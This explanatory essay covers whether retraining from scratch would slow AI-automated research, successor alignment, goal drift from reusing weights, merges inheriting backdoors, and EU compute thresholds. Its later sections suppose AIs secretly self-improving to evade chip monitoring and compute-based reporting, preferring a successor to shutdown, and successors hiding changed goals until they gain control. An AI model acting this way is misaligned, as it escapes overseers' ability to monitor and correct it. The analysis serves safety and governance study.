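Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson, examines how much retraining would slow progress if AI fully automated AI research. In that scenario, better AI finds better algorithms, which produce still better AI, so progress could accelerate without more chips. But training a leading model takes about three months, which might hold the process back.

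Davidson estimates that, without retraining, software efficiency must double about five times before the pace of progress doubles, though the number could be as few as two or more than ten. With retraining, each cycle involves improving the software and then training the next AI. To complete cycles twice as fast, the AI must halve the time for both steps.

Five doublings halve the time for the first step. A sixth doubles training efficiency, which the AI uses to train an equally capable model in half the time instead of a better one in the same time. Retraining therefore raises the number of doublings needed from five to six, which slows the acceleration by only about 20%. Retraining matters more if progress would otherwise accelerate very quickly. For example, if one doubling would have been enough, retraining would require two.

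Davidson also ran a simple simulation, starting from an AI trained with 10²⁹ FLOP over 100 days. In one run of the simulation, software progress went to infinity in about 5 months without retraining and about 16 months with it. (Real progress would reach some limit first.) Retraining has a bigger effect here because training runs still take 100 days when AI research is automated, whereas in the first analysis they have already become shorter by then. When Davidson shortened the initial training run to 30 days, the time with retraining fell from 16 months to 10. Davidson describes both analyses as rough.

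The simulation uses half the compute to find better algorithms and half to keep training the existing AI. It adds up the AI's effective training, which is compute adjusted for the efficiency of the algorithms:

effective training = original training + sum of (new compute × efficiency when used)

In the note's table, the total reaches 2.5 times the original after 100 days and 13 times after 200, although the note's text gives larger figures. The sum includes the original training at full value, however much the algorithms improve. This assumes a perfect warm start, where old weights never limit what the AI can learn later.

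Davidson mentions that Ege Erdil made a version in which every new model has to be trained from scratch, but gives no results from it. In the formula, the original training then drops out of the sum, so a new model must first learn everything the old one knew. For example, suppose the original training amounted to 100 units and current algorithms are four times as efficient as the original ones. The table shows how much new compute each approach needs.

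| Target for effective training | Continuing from the old model | Starting from scratch | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 2.5 | 27.5 | 91% |
| 200 | 25 | 50 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 225 | 250 | 10% |

The fraction of compute saved equals the compute used to train the original model divided by the compute needed to train the target model from scratch. This fraction is large for a slight improvement and shrinks as the improvement gets larger, as researchers also found when they measured the savings from growing networks. In a laboratory with enormous compute and quickly improving algorithms, the old model soon contributes only a small part of the total.

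A compute-limited AI may start from a model that took more compute to train than the AI will ever have. Training the 27-billion-weight model, for example, used 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, while the AI's budget is 3.1 × 10²⁴. If the AI's algorithms were as efficient as those used to train the original, continuing to train that model would bring the total to 8.9 × 10²⁴, about 1.5 times the original. Using the same budget to train a new model from scratch would probably give a worse model than the one the AI already had. To match the existing model from scratch, the AI would need algorithms 1.9 times as efficient.

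Whether the AI can improve on its starting model by training therefore depends largely on how much of the old training's value carries over. If only half did, the total would be about 6 × 10²⁴, only 3% more than the original. OpenAI Five and upcycled models suggest that old weights may limit later learning. Some better algorithms may also require a different network design, which the old weights might not fit at all.

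Davidson notes that some improvements don't require retraining from scratch, such as running models more efficiently or changing how people prompt them. Merging and editing would belong in this group because they take hours instead of months. If they produced large gains, progress might look more like the 5-month simulation than the 16-month one, but the gains measured so far would make little difference.

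### Whether the AI could trust its successor

A more capable successor could also have different goals from the AI that built it. *Successor alignment*, by elifland and niplav, defines this as a problem AIs must solve to build more capable AIs aligned with themselves. People face a similar problem when they build AI.

In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), law professor Salib argues that, for this reason, many AIs would avoid improving themselves. Salib uses words like "want" and "fear" as shorthand for how a goal-seeking system would act, whether or not it has feelings.

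Suppose an AI that makes paper clips builds a stronger AI and rewards it for each paper clip it makes. The two will then compete for the same metal. To avoid this, the first AI could give them both a single shared reward, but they might still learn different goals from it. If the first AI earned its rewards by bending metal, it may have come to value bending for its own sake. The second might find that casting is more efficient and come to value that instead. The second AI would then make more paper clips, but the first would regard it as a failure.

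Researchers have seen simpler versions of this. In one experiment that Salib describes, an AI earned rewards for opening chests with keys. Keys were scarce during training, so it learned to collect all of them. When researchers gave it twice as many keys as chests, it still collected every key before opening the last chest, although it needed only half the keys.

An AI could try to copy its learned goals into a successor, but first it would have to find them among billions of weights. Exact copies would have the same goals, but Salib notes that they could still become rivals. For example, if an AI's goal is to maximise the amount of metal it bends itself, each copy will want to be the one bending the metal.

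Whether an AI holds back from improving itself depends on which of three abilities it gains first: improving itself, recognising the danger of doing so, or aligning a successor. Salib expects it to recognise the danger first and solve alignment last. Progress would then pause at around human level if the AIs were the ones deciding.

This might not reliably stop a compute-limited AI. A single AI could build a successor if it didn't care about the risk or wrongly thought it had solved the problem. Salib thinks AIs could cooperate to prevent this, but an AI acting in secret might be hard to notice. An AI that expects people to shut it down also has less to lose, and might prefer a successor with roughly similar goals to none at all. Some improvements, such as faster hardware, may not affect goals much. Salib accepts that these carry less risk but thinks even running much faster could lead to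 new goals.

### Whether reusing weights preserves goals

A successor made from the AI's own weights would begin with whatever goals those weights contain. This should make a large difference at first, compared with training a new model from random weights. How long the difference lasts depends on how the AI then changes the weights.

A function-preserving enlargement doesn't change how the model behaves, but there is a risk that the training that follows will. On the example budget, that training could take trillions of tokens, far more than developers often need to change a model's behaviour by fine-tuning. Salib warns that further training of an AI's own weights could change its goals.

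Editing changes far fewer weights, but the number of changed weights doesn't reliably predict the effect. Astra's edit to make a small Qwen model express fewer doubts could also change how it behaves when it should be cautious. Thousands of fact edits left Llama 3 8B much worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

The AI could not count on reversing a change afterward, either. Salib points out that a successor whose goals had changed would want to keep its new ones. As a precaution, the AI could edit a copy and leave the original in charge, as Fan and colleagues did with Qwen. The original could then test the copy before giving it any control. But a successor with different goals might hide them until it had control, and a more capable one would be better at hiding them.

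Reading the successor's weights would be a more direct check, but current models are not good enough at it. Astra could often spot a sabotaged small model, but it never found the keyword that triggered the sabotage. Finding a subtle change of goals in a model as large as Astra would be much harder.

### How merges inherit bad traits

Merging also risks copying a donor model's unwanted behaviors, because its task vector includes them along with its skills. Subtracting the task vector of a model trained on toxic text can make the base model less toxic, so adding that vector should make it more toxic.

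How much of a bad trait survives depends on the merging method. Suppose one of five donors acquired a bad trait that raised a weight by 0.5, and the other four left that weight unchanged. A plain average raises it by 0.1. TIES averages only the nonzero changes that agree in sign, so it keeps the full 0.5 before any scaling. A method that keeps one donor's rare skill from being diluted therefore also preserves that donor's rare defects.

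Merging can weaken good traits too. In a weighted average like Cohere's, giving more weight to mathematics or programming leaves less for the safety specialist. A search that scores only mathematics would not penalize any loss of safety.

An AI that downloads donors would therefore need to test each merge for much more than the skill it wants. It could look for known problems, such as toxic answers, but a donor might also contain a hidden response to a secret keyword, which ordinary tests would be unlikely to include. Fine-tuning its own donors would avoid hidden changes made by strangers, but the training could still change the donors' goals.

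### How compute thresholds count reused weights

Governments use training compute to decide which models need closer oversight, so it matters how they count the compute somebody else used to train a model's weights. Under the EU's AI Act, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to pose systemic risk, which adds duties such as reporting serious incidents. In its guidelines, the European Commission also treats 10²³ FLOP as a sign that a model able to generate language is a general-purpose model. The guidelines are not binding, but they set out how the Commission intends to enforce the law.

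Someone who modifies another developer's model normally takes on the legal duties of a provider only if the change is significant. The Commission's rule of thumb is that a change is significant if it uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the modifier can't find out or estimate that figure, the threshold is instead a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for other general-purpose models.

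The example growth run would use 3.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about half of the 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP used for the original model, so it would exceed the limit. If the original were instead a systemic-risk model whose compute the modifier could not estimate, the limit would be 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the same run would fall just below it.

Under a separate rule, developers who merge models or start from existing weights must count the compute used to train those weights toward the total that determines systemic risk. The grown model's total would be 8.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the 10²⁵ threshold, but another month of training on the same 1,000 chips would bring the model up to it.

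The two rules can give very different results for merging. Merging takes almost no compute, so it would hardly count as a modification under the one-third rule, but the donors' training counts toward the total. With three donors fine-tuned from the same base model, the total is about 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP if the base model's training counts once and 1.7 × 10²⁵ if it counts for each donor. The guidelines don't specify which count to use, although counting the same training run three times would make little sense.

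Editing would almost never reach a compute limit. Testing an edit might not count towards the limit, because the guidelines exclude evaluations that don't help to improve a model. Tests used to choose between edits arguably do help, but they would add very little compute even if they counted. At 40% utilisation, a five-hour self-editing session on one H100 would use about 7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, so about 270,000 sessions would fit within a third of the original model's assumed training compute.

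The one-third rule is only a guide. The Commission is mainly concerned with whether a change significantly affects a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. A small edit with a large effect could therefore qualify, but someone would have to notice the effect, since it can't be inferred from the amount of compute used. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently exceed the limit and says it may change its approach.

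An AI acting without authorisation would not report its training to the Commission. Proposals to prevent secret AI development rely more on monitoring large clusters of chips. One of them, Plan A, would make new algorithms public on the assumption that monitors could watch every cluster large enough to use them dangerously. backslashN worries that monitoring will become less effective if leading models need less compute than people thought. Nesov replies that this depends on how much compute the most dangerous abilities require. Merging and editing make monitoring even harder because they can run on a few chips, though their gains so far have been modest.

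OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss. Laboratories would agree not to go below a certain loss until they had become better at understanding and monitoring AI. This would account for better algorithms, which compute limits do not. But pretraining loss does not reflect what a model learns later through reinforcement learning, as Kaplan notes. A merge or edit could also make a finished model more useful without changing the original pretrained model's loss.
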